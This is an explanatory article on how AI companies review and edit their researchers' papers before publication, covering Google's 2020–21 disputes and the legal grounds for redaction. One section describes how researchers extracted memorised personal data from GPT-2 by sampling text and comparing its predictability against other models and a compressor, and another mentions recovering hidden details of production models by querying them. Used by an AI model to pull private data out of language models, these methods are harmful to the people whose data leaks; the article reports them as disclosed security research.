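# Pre-publication review of AI ethics and safety research in companies: the role of legal review and its limits

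## What pre-publication review is and who takes part

Pre-publication review is any check that a company makes on research before its researchers may publish it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ many of the people who study the faults of those systems, such as leaks of personal data, unequal treatment of different groups, or dangerous behaviour. Colleagues, managers, lawyers and press staff may read these researchers' papers before publication, and some of them can change, delay or stop a paper. Peer review is a separate process, in which a journal or conference asks independent scientists to judge the work. A paper by a company researcher normally has to pass both.

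Legal review is the part of pre-publication review in which lawyers check a paper for breaches of law or contract and for disclosures that would harm the company's legal position. A lawyer may object to a sentence to protect the company from a lawsuit or from bad publicity, and the author may not be able to tell which from the request.

Reviewers' demands vary in how much they affect a paper. A redaction removes specific information from the text, such as a detail of a model's internal design. A substantive edit changes what a paper claims, how strongly it claims it, or what evidence it shows. A veto is the company's right to prevent publication.

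Redactions and substantive edits can overlap. In 2020, Google researchers removed all references to Google products from a study on content recommendation after a company review, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*; an earlier draft had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns. Removing a product's name looks like a redaction, but it is also a substantive edit, because readers no longer learn that the finding may concern a service they use every day. Changes of wording are easier to classify. Nicholas Carlini, then a security researcher at Google, complained to colleagues in February 2021 that company lawyers had made him and his co-authors replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Those are substantive edits whatever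 the lawyers' motive was. Google said the researchers had used some legal terms inaccurately.

### From draft to publication

No large AI company appears to have published its full procedure for reviewing papers, though some publish parts of related procedures. Google's *Getting Approval*, a public guide for staff who want to release code, trained models or datasets, describes a check against the company's AI Principles and a decision by the proposer's manager. Microsoft has a public page about its research ethics programme, which supports an institutional review board, a committee that examines studies involving human participants. Neither document specifies what a lawyer or press officer may do to a finished manuscript. Most of what outsiders know about that comes from emails and interviews about Google, and there is much less evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Other companies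 may well arrange the stages differently.

Some checks begin before there is a draft. An ethics board must review a study of human participants before it starts. In 2020 Google introduced a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain subjects. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, recommended in a white paper that research leaders consider a project's possible harmful consequences earlier. An objection at that stage wastes less of the researcher's work, but it also leaves less evidence for outsiders because the paper may never be written.

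Once a draft exists, the authors' colleagues and manager judge its technical quality, looking for errors, weak evidence and missing literature. Google staff described this stage in an open letter about a paper by Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of the company's Ethical AI team. According to the letter, as reported in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), a subject expert and Gebru's manager approved the paper, and nearly 30 colleagues assessed it before it entered PubApprove, an internal approval system. Colleagues can only advise at this stage. The manager's approval counts for more but may not be final.

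Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, gave the company's side in an email to staff, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that every paper going outside the company had to pass review and that reviewers needed two weeks. They often asked for changes and sometimes found a paper unsuitable for submission. He said a "cross functional" team, with members from several departments, had reviewed Gebru's paper and found that it ignored relevant research. An ordinary peer reviewer might make the same complaint, but an author can send a paper rejected by one conference to another, while an employee whose company rejects a paper has nowhere else to take it.

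The check for confidential information is probably the least controversial. Eight current and former Google employees told Reuters that the company's standard review looked for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and it loses its legal protection once published. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before filing for a patent generally loses the right to one, while American law allows a year after publication to file. Reviewers with these concerns would naturally ask for a redaction, or for a short delay while the company's patent lawyers file.

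Lawyers may also object to what a paper says about the law, other companies, or the company's own conduct, and they can ask for rewording or deletion. Resolving such objections can take a long time. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reports that Google's researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails over one paper. The draft had described how a language model disclosing memorised text could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, and the authors removed the mention of those legal risks after the company's reviews.

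Security reviewers, or research leaders acting in that role, ask whether a paper would help an attacker. If it describes a flaw in a system that people still use, they can ask the authors to leave out details or accept an embargo, a fixed delay in publishing the finished research. Computer security researchers have long accepted short embargoes so that a product's maker can repair it before publication. People disagree about how far this reasoning should extend. Carlini (2025) argued in *Career Update* that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He wrote the piece to explain why he was leaving Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

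Press and policy staff consider how journalists, customers and regulators will read the paper. Their formal power is unclear. Gebru wrote that she told the public relations and policy teams about her paper before she began writing it, and that in two months they contacted her only to ask for updates. Managers can also make requests about tone. A senior Google manager reviewing the recommendation study told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges.

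Product managers have a say as well. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, quotes a Google employee who found that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, the company's oldest businesses. Gebru recalled that Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division, told her that product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision. So at Google, at least in this case, reviewers supplied objections and executives decided. The author did not learn who had objected. Her manager read the objections aloud to her from a document labelled "privileged and confidential". (Attorney-client privilege is the rule that people need not disclose in court the confidential communications they make to get or give legal advice.)

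Review can be much lighter than this. Before she joined Google, Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division and co-wrote *Gender Shades*, which found higher error rates for darker-skinned women in commercial facial recognition, including Microsoft's. According to Simonite, she had given her managers little warning that the study covered a Microsoft product. A product manager questioned her about it, and the laboratory then promoted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. Microsoft was known for keeping its researchers somewhat separate from its business. At Google, research managers told staff in February 2021 that they were trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. By Dean's count, Google had more than 1,000 research projects in a year, so reviewing all of them closely would have been impractical.

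More recent reports suggest tighter control. DeepMind researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper merited publication, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Huang and Weinberg, in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, reported that Meta had added a further review for its Fundamental AI Research laboratory. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds that some employees saw this review as a limit on their scientific freedom. According to the blog post *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defends its own changes on the grounds that researchers learn sooner which work they can publish and so waste less effort.

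### Why a company can control its researchers' papers

A company has power over its employees' papers first because it usually owns the copyright. Under United States law, a text that an employee writes as part of the job belongs to the employer from the start, unless the two have agreed otherwise in writing. British law has a similar rule. The employee therefore needs the company's permission to sign a publisher's contract. Microsoft Research gives this permission in advance through its open access policy, which authorises researchers to sign standard publication agreements and reserves a licence for the company to post their papers in its own repository.

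Copyright protects a paper's wording but not its facts or ideas, so ownership alone would not stop a researcher from describing a result in other words. Confidentiality is a stronger restriction, because employees promise to keep company information secret and a company can dismiss or sue someone who breaks the promise. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for what it described as violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information". The three dispute this and told The Wall Street Journal, in a story Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

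Some contracts restrict criticism as well as the disclosure of secrets. Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain found a clause in their contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. After protests in 2026, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of a worker's agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure, which is roughly a report of crime, breach of law or danger that the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest. An ordinary research paper about a model's weaknesses will often fall outside that definition.

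In practice, a company has less control over publication than its contracts give it. Carlini wrote that he had been able to publish at DeepMind only because he was willing to force his way through regardless of the rules. He acknowledged that being able to leave such a job was a privilege. A junior researcher who needs the salary, and perhaps a work visa, is in a weaker position.

### Employees, university co-authors and outside evaluators

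Everything above applies most fully to employees. A university co-author has a different employer and owes the company only what she has agreed to. Gebru wrote her paper with six others, four of them from Google, according to Fortune's *Google fires AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru* (2020), and the company asked her either to retract it or to remove the names of the Google employees. Google had no such power over Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, or the graduate student Bender had brought in. The conference accepted the paper. Google could forbid its staff to appear as authors, but it could not keep the text from readers once outsiders also had it. A university researcher who works with a company's private data or unreleased models will usually have signed a confidentiality agreement first, whose terms then determine how freely she can publish.

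An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that assesses a company's models or safety practices. A contract sets out what it may see and publish, and some of these contracts forbid it to publish confidential information without the company's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, agreed to such an arrangement with Anthropic in 2026. The evaluator still employs its own staff and keeps its own name, but the more it sees, the more reason the company has to want a say in what it publishes.

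### The conflict of interest

The company has a lawful interest in protecting its trade secrets and its users' right to privacy, and in not publishing methods that attackers could use. But it can also edit research about its own products, and readers who rely on that research cannot tell from the paper whether reviewers left it alone or rewrote its conclusions.

A veto on publication distorts the research record even when everything published is true. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind blocked some papers, including comparisons in which Gemini, Google's family of AI models, did badly against competitors. Someone who read all of DeepMind's published comparisons would then get too favourable a picture of Gemini, however carefully they read each one. The blog post *On Google and intellectual freedom* describes the effect after Gebru's departure,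 when its writer no longer knew how to place work from Google's research arm.

Other industries have long had this problem. Simonite notes that independent experts treat company-funded research on toxicity or pollution with suspicion. Company research is harder to set aside in AI because few universities have the data and computing power to repeat it. Heavy editing can also hurt the companies themselves. Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, tried to save the disputed paper by telling executives that publishing it would support the claim that Google could police itself.

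The information that companies need to protect is often the same information that readers need. A person with knowledge of past dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. A rule that lets the company remove whatever is confidential would therefore let it remove some of the most important findings, quite possibly in good faith.

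Three safeguards may reduce the problem. A company can separate the legal check from substantive editing, so that a lawyer may point out a breach of contract but may not decide how worrying a result should sound. It can keep a change record, which lists each change reviewers requested, who requested it, why, and how the authors responded. It can also grant a researcher override, an author's right to publish despite a reviewer's objection, usually within stated limits. Gebru asked for something close to a change record in late 2020, when she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, but Google refused.

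## The Google disputes of 2020 and 2021

Google's disputes with its AI researchers are the best-documented case of a company altering research before publication, because employees gave reporters internal emails, drafts and a recording of a staff meeting. The disputes began with the "sensitive topics" review, which three employees said Google introduced in June 2020.

### The "sensitive topics" review

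Google listed dozens of sensitive topics on internal web pages, according to the Reuters investigation in Insurance Journal. They included the analysis of faces and emotions, and software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included China, Iran and Israel, the oil, insurance and telecoms industries, home security, location data, religion, self-driving vehicles and COVID-19. Some topics directly concerned Google's own business, such as bias in its services and systems that recommend content, which YouTube depends on.

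Google said that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Because lawyers and press staff advised on the same projects, researchers may have found it hard to tell whether a project posed a legal problem or would only embarrass the company.

Reuters identified three papers whose authors Google had asked not to show its technology in a bad light. At least one of these requests came shortly before publication, when a manager told researchers studying recommendation systems to strike a positive tone. Their draft described "concerns" that such systems can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and "insufficient diversity of content", and can lead to "political polarization". The corresponding passage in the published paper, *What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values*, says that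 the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Reuters quoted only fragments, so its report does not establish how much discussion of harm remained elsewhere in the paper. The published version did not credit the Google researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

The second paper concerned software for understanding a foreign language. According to one source, company reviewers asked the authors to soften a reference to Google Translate's mistakes. The authors say in the published text that they used Google Translate, and in a separate sentence that part of their method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations". Readers can still infer that Google Translate made errors, but only by connecting the two sentences. The third paper was the study of memorised text that led to Nicholas Carlini's complaint about lawyers.

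Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with important studies of technology's harms. Mitchell said the company risked "a serious problem of censorship" if it blocked papers on grounds that good peer reviewers would not accept. Taken literally, her test is too strict. A peer reviewer would never ask an author to remove a trade secret, yet few researchers would call it censorship if a company did. The test works better for the changes to the recommendation paper, because no trade secret or breach of contract seems to have been at stake.

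### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google concerned *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors argued that developers were making these models ever larger without weighing the drawbacks. Training them uses a great deal of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models. Text collected from the web over-represents some groups and contains prejudices that the models reproduce, and the collections are too large to document properly. The authors also warned that readers attribute meaning to fluent text even though the model only strings words together by probability, hence the "parrot" in the title. They recommended that developers consider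 these drawbacks before starting and choose and document their data more carefully.

The paper's subject was close to Google's main business, because the company had used a language model called BERT in its search engine since 2019. In November 2020 executives told Gebru to either withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She replied with a list of conditions and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet them. In early December Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately. Megan Kacholia, the vice president involved, also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her for questioning the order.

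In his explanation to staff, Jeff Dean mainly criticized the paper's quality. He said its authors had described the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research on efficiency, and had discussed bias without considering recent work on reducing it. He also complained that they had submitted it for approval only a day before the conference deadline. He returned to the subject at a staff meeting in February 2021, a recording of which Reuters reported on in *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*. He objected that the paper cited a figure that was wrong by nearly a hundredfold when better statistics were available, and that it left out Google's efforts to cut emissions. Gebru defended the citation and said it looked bad for Google to be so defensive about a paper that many of its peer institutions had cited.

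The figure was probably Emma Strubell and colleagues' 2019 estimate of the carbon emitted during an automated search for a better model design. In April 2021 a group of engineers including Dean published a paper in which they calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high for Google's own data centres. If Dean meant this estimate, he was right about the error, but the correction was published too late for Gebru to cite.

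Even a correct criticism does not explain the order to withdraw. Authors usually fix a missing reference or a doubtful number by revising the text, and Dean did not make clear in his email why Gebru could not do the same. His complaint about the late submission is a stronger procedural objection, but it has no bearing on whether the findings were sound. Gebru accused Google of reviewing her work differently because of her identity, and nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting her. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

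A version of the paper appeared online in January 2021 without any Google affiliation. It listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as a co-author, and Mitchell said through a lawyer that the company had ordered the removal of her real name. According to the acknowledgements, seven people did the work and an employer required some of them to remove their names. Google therefore kept some contributors' names off the paper without stopping its argument from reaching readers. The following month Google fired Mitchell for moving electronic files outside the company. She said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

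### The extraction paper and the lawyers' edits

Most of the evidence about the lawyers' own role comes from the paper on memorised text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether someone who can only query a language model can recover passages from its training text. Four of the twelve authors worked at Google, and the others were at OpenAI, Apple and several universities.

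Many researchers had assumed such recovery was unlikely. A model that memorises its training text should predict that text much better than text it has never seen, and large models showed almost no such gap on average. The team suspected the average hid some exceptions. They chose to test GPT-2 partly to avoid exposing anyone's private data, since OpenAI had already released the model and had trained it on public web pages.

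The researchers first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of text, using three ways of starting it off. They then looked for samples that were unusually easy for GPT-2 to predict. Ordinary repetitive text is also easy to predict, so several of their measures compared GPT-2 with something else, such as a smaller model or a standard file-compression program. If a random string of characters was easy for GPT-2 to predict but the compressor could not shorten it, the string had probably come from the training data. They selected 1,800 samples this way, searched for them on the web, and had OpenAI check them against the original data.

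The researchers confirmed 604 samples as memorised. With the best combination of methods, 67% of samples were copies. Of the confirmed samples, 46 contained individuals' names and 32 contained contact details, half of which belonged to private people. Larger models memorised more. In a test using web addresses repeated within a single training document, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra help.

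The method targeted OpenAI's model but applies to any language model, including Google's. On 8 February 2021 Nicholas Carlini sent hundreds of colleagues a roughly 1,200-word email about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. He objected to the replacement of "concerns" and "dangers" with milder words. According to Reuters, he wrote that lawyers had also required the authors to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google technology, and the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content. He compared a lawyer's insistence on nicer wording to "Big Brother stepping in".

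Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said it had no objection to the topics. Its explanation that the authors had misused legal terms is plausible for "breach", which has a defined meaning in data protection law, but much less so for "concerns".

### What the public text can confirm

The authors posted the paper on 14 December 2020, after Google's review. Outsiders can check whether the posted version fits Carlini's description, but they cannot compare it with the draft that the lawyers edited, which is not public.

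| Edit Carlini described | First public version |
|---|---|
| "concerns" changed to "considerations" | One heading is "Ethical Considerations", but the text below it contains "ethical concerns" |
| "dangers" changed to "risks" | One heading is "Risks of Training Data Extraction", but the conclusion mentions "the dangers of memorization" |
| "breach" deleted | The word is absent |
| "sensitive" deleted | The word appears repeatedly |
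| References to Google technology deleted | Gmail's autocomplete and Google's T5 model remain |
| Finding on copyrighted content deleted | No such finding appears |

The match is partial. Lawyers may have objected only to particular sentences, or the authors may have refused some of the changes; it is unclear which from the email as Reuters quotes it. One of the surviving references is unflattering to Google, since the authors name T5 among leading models trained without privacy-protecting techniques. They also kept a sentence that calls memorisation a "privacy infringement" when it causes data to be used outside its intended context. It is odd that the lawyers let this term stand if they were correcting legal terms.

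The paper's treatment of copyright fits Carlini's account best. The authors report that they extracted an entire 1,450-line source code file, and that they could almost never recover the authorship notices or terms of use for the code they found. Both facts matter to a copyright lawyer, but the authors do not discuss copyright law. In the introduction they quote the view that the "degree of copying" from any one work is likely to be minimal, and present it as the prevailing opinion about memorisation. The quotation comes from a submission on intellectual property that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made to the United States patent office. Readers would have to follow the reference to learn that the results bear on a legal argument.

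Four of the co-authors, none of whom had listed Google as an employer on the paper, made that argument themselves on a blog at the University of California, Berkeley. Their post, reprinted as *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), describes how GPT-3, OpenAI's next and larger model, reproduced about 240 words of a Harry Potter novel before making a mistake. They point out that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and OpenAI had both defended training models on copyrighted text partly on the assumption that models rarely repeat it, and write that their findings weaken this defence. They also argue that memorising personal data probably falls short of the "appropriate security" that European privacy law requires.

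According to Reuters' source, the authors had removed mention of these same two legal risks from the draft. The post shows that researchers on the project held these views and thought them worth publishing. However, it may not reproduce the deleted passages, and the Harry Potter example may never have been in the draft, since the paper's experiments were on GPT-2.

Carlini (2020) described the research on Google's blog the day after the paper appeared, in a post titled *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*. He explained the leaks of names, phone numbers and addresses and referred several times to "risks", but did not mention copyright. The title uses "considerations", the word he later said lawyers had substituted for "concerns". He also used "concern" and "sensitive data" in the post, so Google had evidently not banned those words everywhere. Willison, in *Does GPT-2 Know Your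 Phone Number?*, dates the Berkeley post to the same month, December 2020. Readers at the time therefore learned different things about the legal consequences depending on which blog they read.

Carlini and colleagues later revised the paper and published it in 2021 at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference. A sentence in the abstract that began "For example, we find that larger models are more vulnerable" in the first version begins "Worryingly, we find" in the revised one. They may have been restoring a word that lawyers had removed, since Carlini's email gave "worrying" as an example of the language lawyers objected to. They may equally have been polishing the text for the conference, and "Worryingly" had already appeared near the end of the first version. They don't tell readers in either version that company lawyers edited the paper. The first version's acknowledgements thank eleven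 people for comments without identifying any of them as a company reviewer.

### Promised changes and Carlini's departure

At the February 2021 staff meeting, Google's research executives said they were working to regain trust. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that the company needed to become comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said the new risk questionnaire would also help scientists navigate the reviews, and that Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June. She added that a consulting firm would assess racial equity in the AI organisation.

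Neither the questionnaire nor Ghahramani's clarified rules appear to be public, and it is unclear whether Google met its deadline. The promises, as Reuters reported them, dealt more with confusion and delay than with the complaint in Carlini's email. Executives did not say that lawyers would stop changing the wording of findings or that authors could refuse such changes.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) says in its abstract that memorisation "violates privacy (exposing user data)". All six authors gave Google as an affiliation, so staff could still publish blunt statements on the subject two years after the dispute. The reviewers may have become more tolerant, or Carlini may have become better at resisting them, which is closer to how he described his later years at the company.

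Carlini announced in March 2025 that he was leaving Google after seven years. He had joined Google Brain, the research group that Google merged into DeepMind in 2023. He criticized DeepMind's leadership but praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he arrived. He believed that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief" or the promotional language of a press release.

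The remark about legal hedging resembles his 2021 complaint, but he did not mention the extraction paper or the lawyers who edited it. He had given colleagues more specific criticisms but saw no compelling public interest in publishing them. His departure is therefore weak evidence about whether the 2021 reforms worked, especially because the merger had put different people in charge of publication and DeepMind had since tightened its rules for other reasons.

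Carlini moved to Anthropic, initially for a year. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to its staff, from junior researchers to founders, and concluded that the company treated safety work as research to be published and kept its product work private. He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether another researcher would get the same assurances.

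## What a legal reviewer may properly check

Google's lawyers were right to correct any legal terms that the extraction paper misused. There are several other good legal reasons to change or hold back a draft, and they call for different remedies. A patent problem justifies only a delay until the company has filed for the patent, whereas the authors have to remove a trade secret from the text. In most cases a small change is enough and the findings can stay as they are.

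### Trade secrets and other people's confidential information

In the United States, information must meet three conditions to count as a trade secret, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for criminal cases from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. The information must actually be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it, and it must have economic value because it is secret. The U.S. Code (2021) includes scientific and technical information in the definition, such as methods and program code. EU law has nearly identical conditions.

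An author can check a trade secret objection against these conditions. If a colleague has already described a training method in a public talk, the company can no longer call it secret. Employees' own skills are not trade secrets either, even those they developed at the company.

A novel compilation of public information can be a trade secret. If a team trained a model only on public datasets, for example, the proportions in which it mixed them may still qualify. For a paper about bias in that model, the smallest edit that protects the secret would probably be to leave out the proportions but still name the datasets. If the reviewer deleted the whole description of the training data, readers could no longer judge where the bias might come from.

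Test results are harder to classify. Competitors would like to know how often a company's model gives dangerous medical advice, so the company could argue that the failure rate has value because it is secret. That argument looks weak if the model is on sale, since any customer can measure the rate. It is stronger for an unreleased model, but then the company only needs to delay publication until the model is released.

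*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) is an example of a narrow redaction. The researchers worked out the size of an internal layer in two OpenAI models by querying them, and OpenAI confirmed the numbers. The researchers left the two numbers out of the paper and destroyed the data under a disclosure agreement. They still published the method and its approximate cost, and reported that it had worked, so readers lost very little.

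Information that belongs to someone else needs a stricter check, because the company has no right to release it. When a hospital lends a company patient messages to test a chatbot, the contract will usually specify what the company must keep confidential, which may include much more than trade secrets. The reviewer should first ask the hospital for permission, which takes time. If the hospital refuses, the researchers may be able to report totals without quoting messages, unless the contract also restricts results derived from the data.

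### Patents

An invention must be new to be patented, and the inventor's own paper can disqualify it. Under section 102 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, a printed publication before the filing date normally rules out a patent, unless the disclosure comes from the inventor and appears one year or less before filing. If the inventor has already disclosed the invention publicly, someone else's later publication of the same thing within that year doesn't rule out a patent either.

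Europe has no such general grace period. According to the European Patent Office's *European Patent Guide*, anything available to the public anywhere in the world before the filing date counts against an application, even if the applicant disclosed it. The form of disclosure does not matter, so a conference talk can harm an application as much as a paper can. Article 55 of the *European Patent Convention* makes two exceptions for disclosures in the six months before filing. One covers an evident abuse against the applicant, such as a leak in breach of confidence. The other covers display at certain official international exhibitions, which do not include ordinary AI conferences.

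A paper destroys an invention's novelty in Europe only if it clearly discloses the invention to a specialist. If researchers report that a safety filter missed a third of harmful requests but do not explain how it works, the company can normally still patent the filter. A patent lawyer therefore has little reason to object to most papers about a model's faults.

The delay can also be short. The EPO's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023) is a record of one of Google's patent applications for the Transformer, the neural network design on which most current language models are based. It gives the earliest American filing date as 23 May 2017 and dates the paper that introduced the design, *Attention Is All You Need*, to 12 June 2017, 20 days later. Google filed its international application on 23 May 2018, the last day on which it could rely on the first filing date.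 It is unclear from these dates whether the patent work delayed the paper at all.

Google filed a second American application on 4 August 2017, after the paper was public. An early filing date protects only what the application describes. If the paper disclosed a feature that Google first described to the patent office in August, the paper would count against a European claim to that feature. Patent lawyers therefore need to see the nearly finished paper, not just a summary, and should receive it early, but this does not justify letting them rewrite it.

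### Personal data

A researcher may have to collect personal data to prove that a model repeats it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, personal data means any information about an identifiable person. Publishing it requires a lawful basis, and a company should not use more of it than its purpose requires. A paper that printed a stranger's phone number to show that a model had memorised it would probably use more personal data than necessary, because readers can understand the result without the number.

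The smallest fix is to mask the personal details and keep the counts. "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (Carlini et al.) blacks out one person's name and contact details in its opening example. Masking a name may not be enough if the rest of the passage is distinctive and someone could find the original with a web search. The researchers can then shorten the passage or describe it in their own words. These changes should not take long, and they leave the finding unchanged. Lawyers also need to specify which country's law they mean, because the GDPR requires member states to reconcile privacy with academic expression and the exemptions differ.

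Memorisation also affects the company's own legal position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of national privacy regulators, addressed it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the board's view that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Regulators are to decide case by case, and a model can count as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. An extraction experiment is therefore evidence about whether the GDPR applies to the model itself.

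No general rule in the GDPR forbids a company to publish evidence that a model disclosed personal data, though a company lawyer has an obvious reason to worry about it. The lawyer can insist on removing an individual's address from the paper, but has no similar privacy argument for removing the percentage of attempts in which the model disclosed an address.

In autumn 2026 EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The governments would keep the current definition of personal data, clarify when a person counts as identifiable, and exempt scientific research from certain obligations. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so reviewers should still apply the GDPR as it stands.

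### Software licences and claims about competitors

Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the seller's permission. This is called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by adding such a ban to its licence. A similar term could apply when an AI researcher compares the company's model with a rival's.

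The reviewer should find the exact clause, because terms vary. Amazon's cloud business, for example, has allowed customers to publish benchmark results if they include enough information for others to repeat the test and let Amazon test their products in return. The authors can meet the first condition by adding detail, which also improves the paper. Where the clause requires consent, a short delay to ask for it is reasonable. If the seller refuses, the authors can drop that product from the comparison and tell readers that a licence prevented them from including it. Database researchers have often written "System A" instead of a product's name, but this may not satisfy a clause that bans publication of any result.

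A contract clause that restricts publishing test results may be unenforceable. In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using a term that forbade customers to publish reviews or test results without its consent. The court relied partly on the term's misleading wording, so the ruling doesn't invalidate every similar clause. A lawyer who finds one has to decide whether it is likely to be enforceable.

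Claims about a competitor can also lead to a defamation suit. The rival generally has to show that the company published a false and damaging statement, though in England the company has to prove that the statement was true. England also requires a business to show serious financial loss, and since 2013 it has given special protection to peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals. Preprints, which are posted before peer review, do not qualify.

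If a draft calls a competitor's safety filter "a sham", the lawyer can reasonably ask the authors to replace this with what they measured, for instance that the filter blocked 12 of 100 harmful requests on a given date, and to identify the version they tested. If they have no evidence that the competitor meant to deceive anyone, they should delete the accusation. The low score can remain, even if it embarrasses the competitor. When the result is surprising, it is sensible to give the competitor a few days to point out errors.

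Companies may also worry that a court will treat a comparative paper as advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), one drug maker had sponsored a journal article comparing treatments for premature babies. An American appeals court held that an article's conclusions on a contested scientific question are not grounds for a false-advertising claim if the article describes its data and methods accurately. This protection does not extend to fabricated data.

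### Export control

The United States restricts exports of some technology with military uses, and a company may need a licence to share it with a foreign employee even inside the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these rules for technology that also has civilian uses. According to BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, these rules do not cover the results of research that scientists ordinarily publish and share, if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so.

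Pre-publication review can affect whether the exception applies. Researchers keep it if the review is solely to protect patent rights and delays publication only temporarily, or if a sponsor checks solely that they have not accidentally disclosed proprietary information it gave them. Florida International University, in *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, tells its staff to treat a sponsor's demand to withhold results for any other reason as a publication restriction. BIS has no separate provision in this rule for a company that reviews its own employees' papers, so it is less clear how much an employer could edit before the researchers lost the exception.

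Withholding part of the research can bring that part under export controls. If a company removes a detailed appendix from a paper on AI chip design to protect its business, the published paper remains outside the export rules, but the appendix comes under them. Whether the company needs a licence to send the appendix to an engineer abroad depends on the technology and the destination. If the company later lifts the restriction, the appendix can qualify as fundamental research again.

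A chip supplier may have given the researchers export-controlled technical data for a project, and that data stays controlled even when used in fundamental research. If the paper includes any of it, the lawyer should identify those details so that the researchers can remove them, or hold the paper briefly while specialists check how the rules classify them. An objection that a topic is "sensitive for export reasons" is too vague, since most ordinary AI research intended for publication needs no licence.

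### Companies preparing to list their shares

A company that plans to sell shares to the American public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Before it files, it generally may not promote the shares, and regulators can treat enthusiastic publicity about the business as promotion. After filing, it faces limits on written offers until the registration takes effect. Rules from 2005 protect certain communications that are made more than 30 days before filing and do not mention the offering. They also protect factual information that the company regularly publishes for people other than investors. A technical paper from a laboratory that publishes often will usually resemble this routine information more than promotion, but a lawyer would want to check the accompanying announcement.

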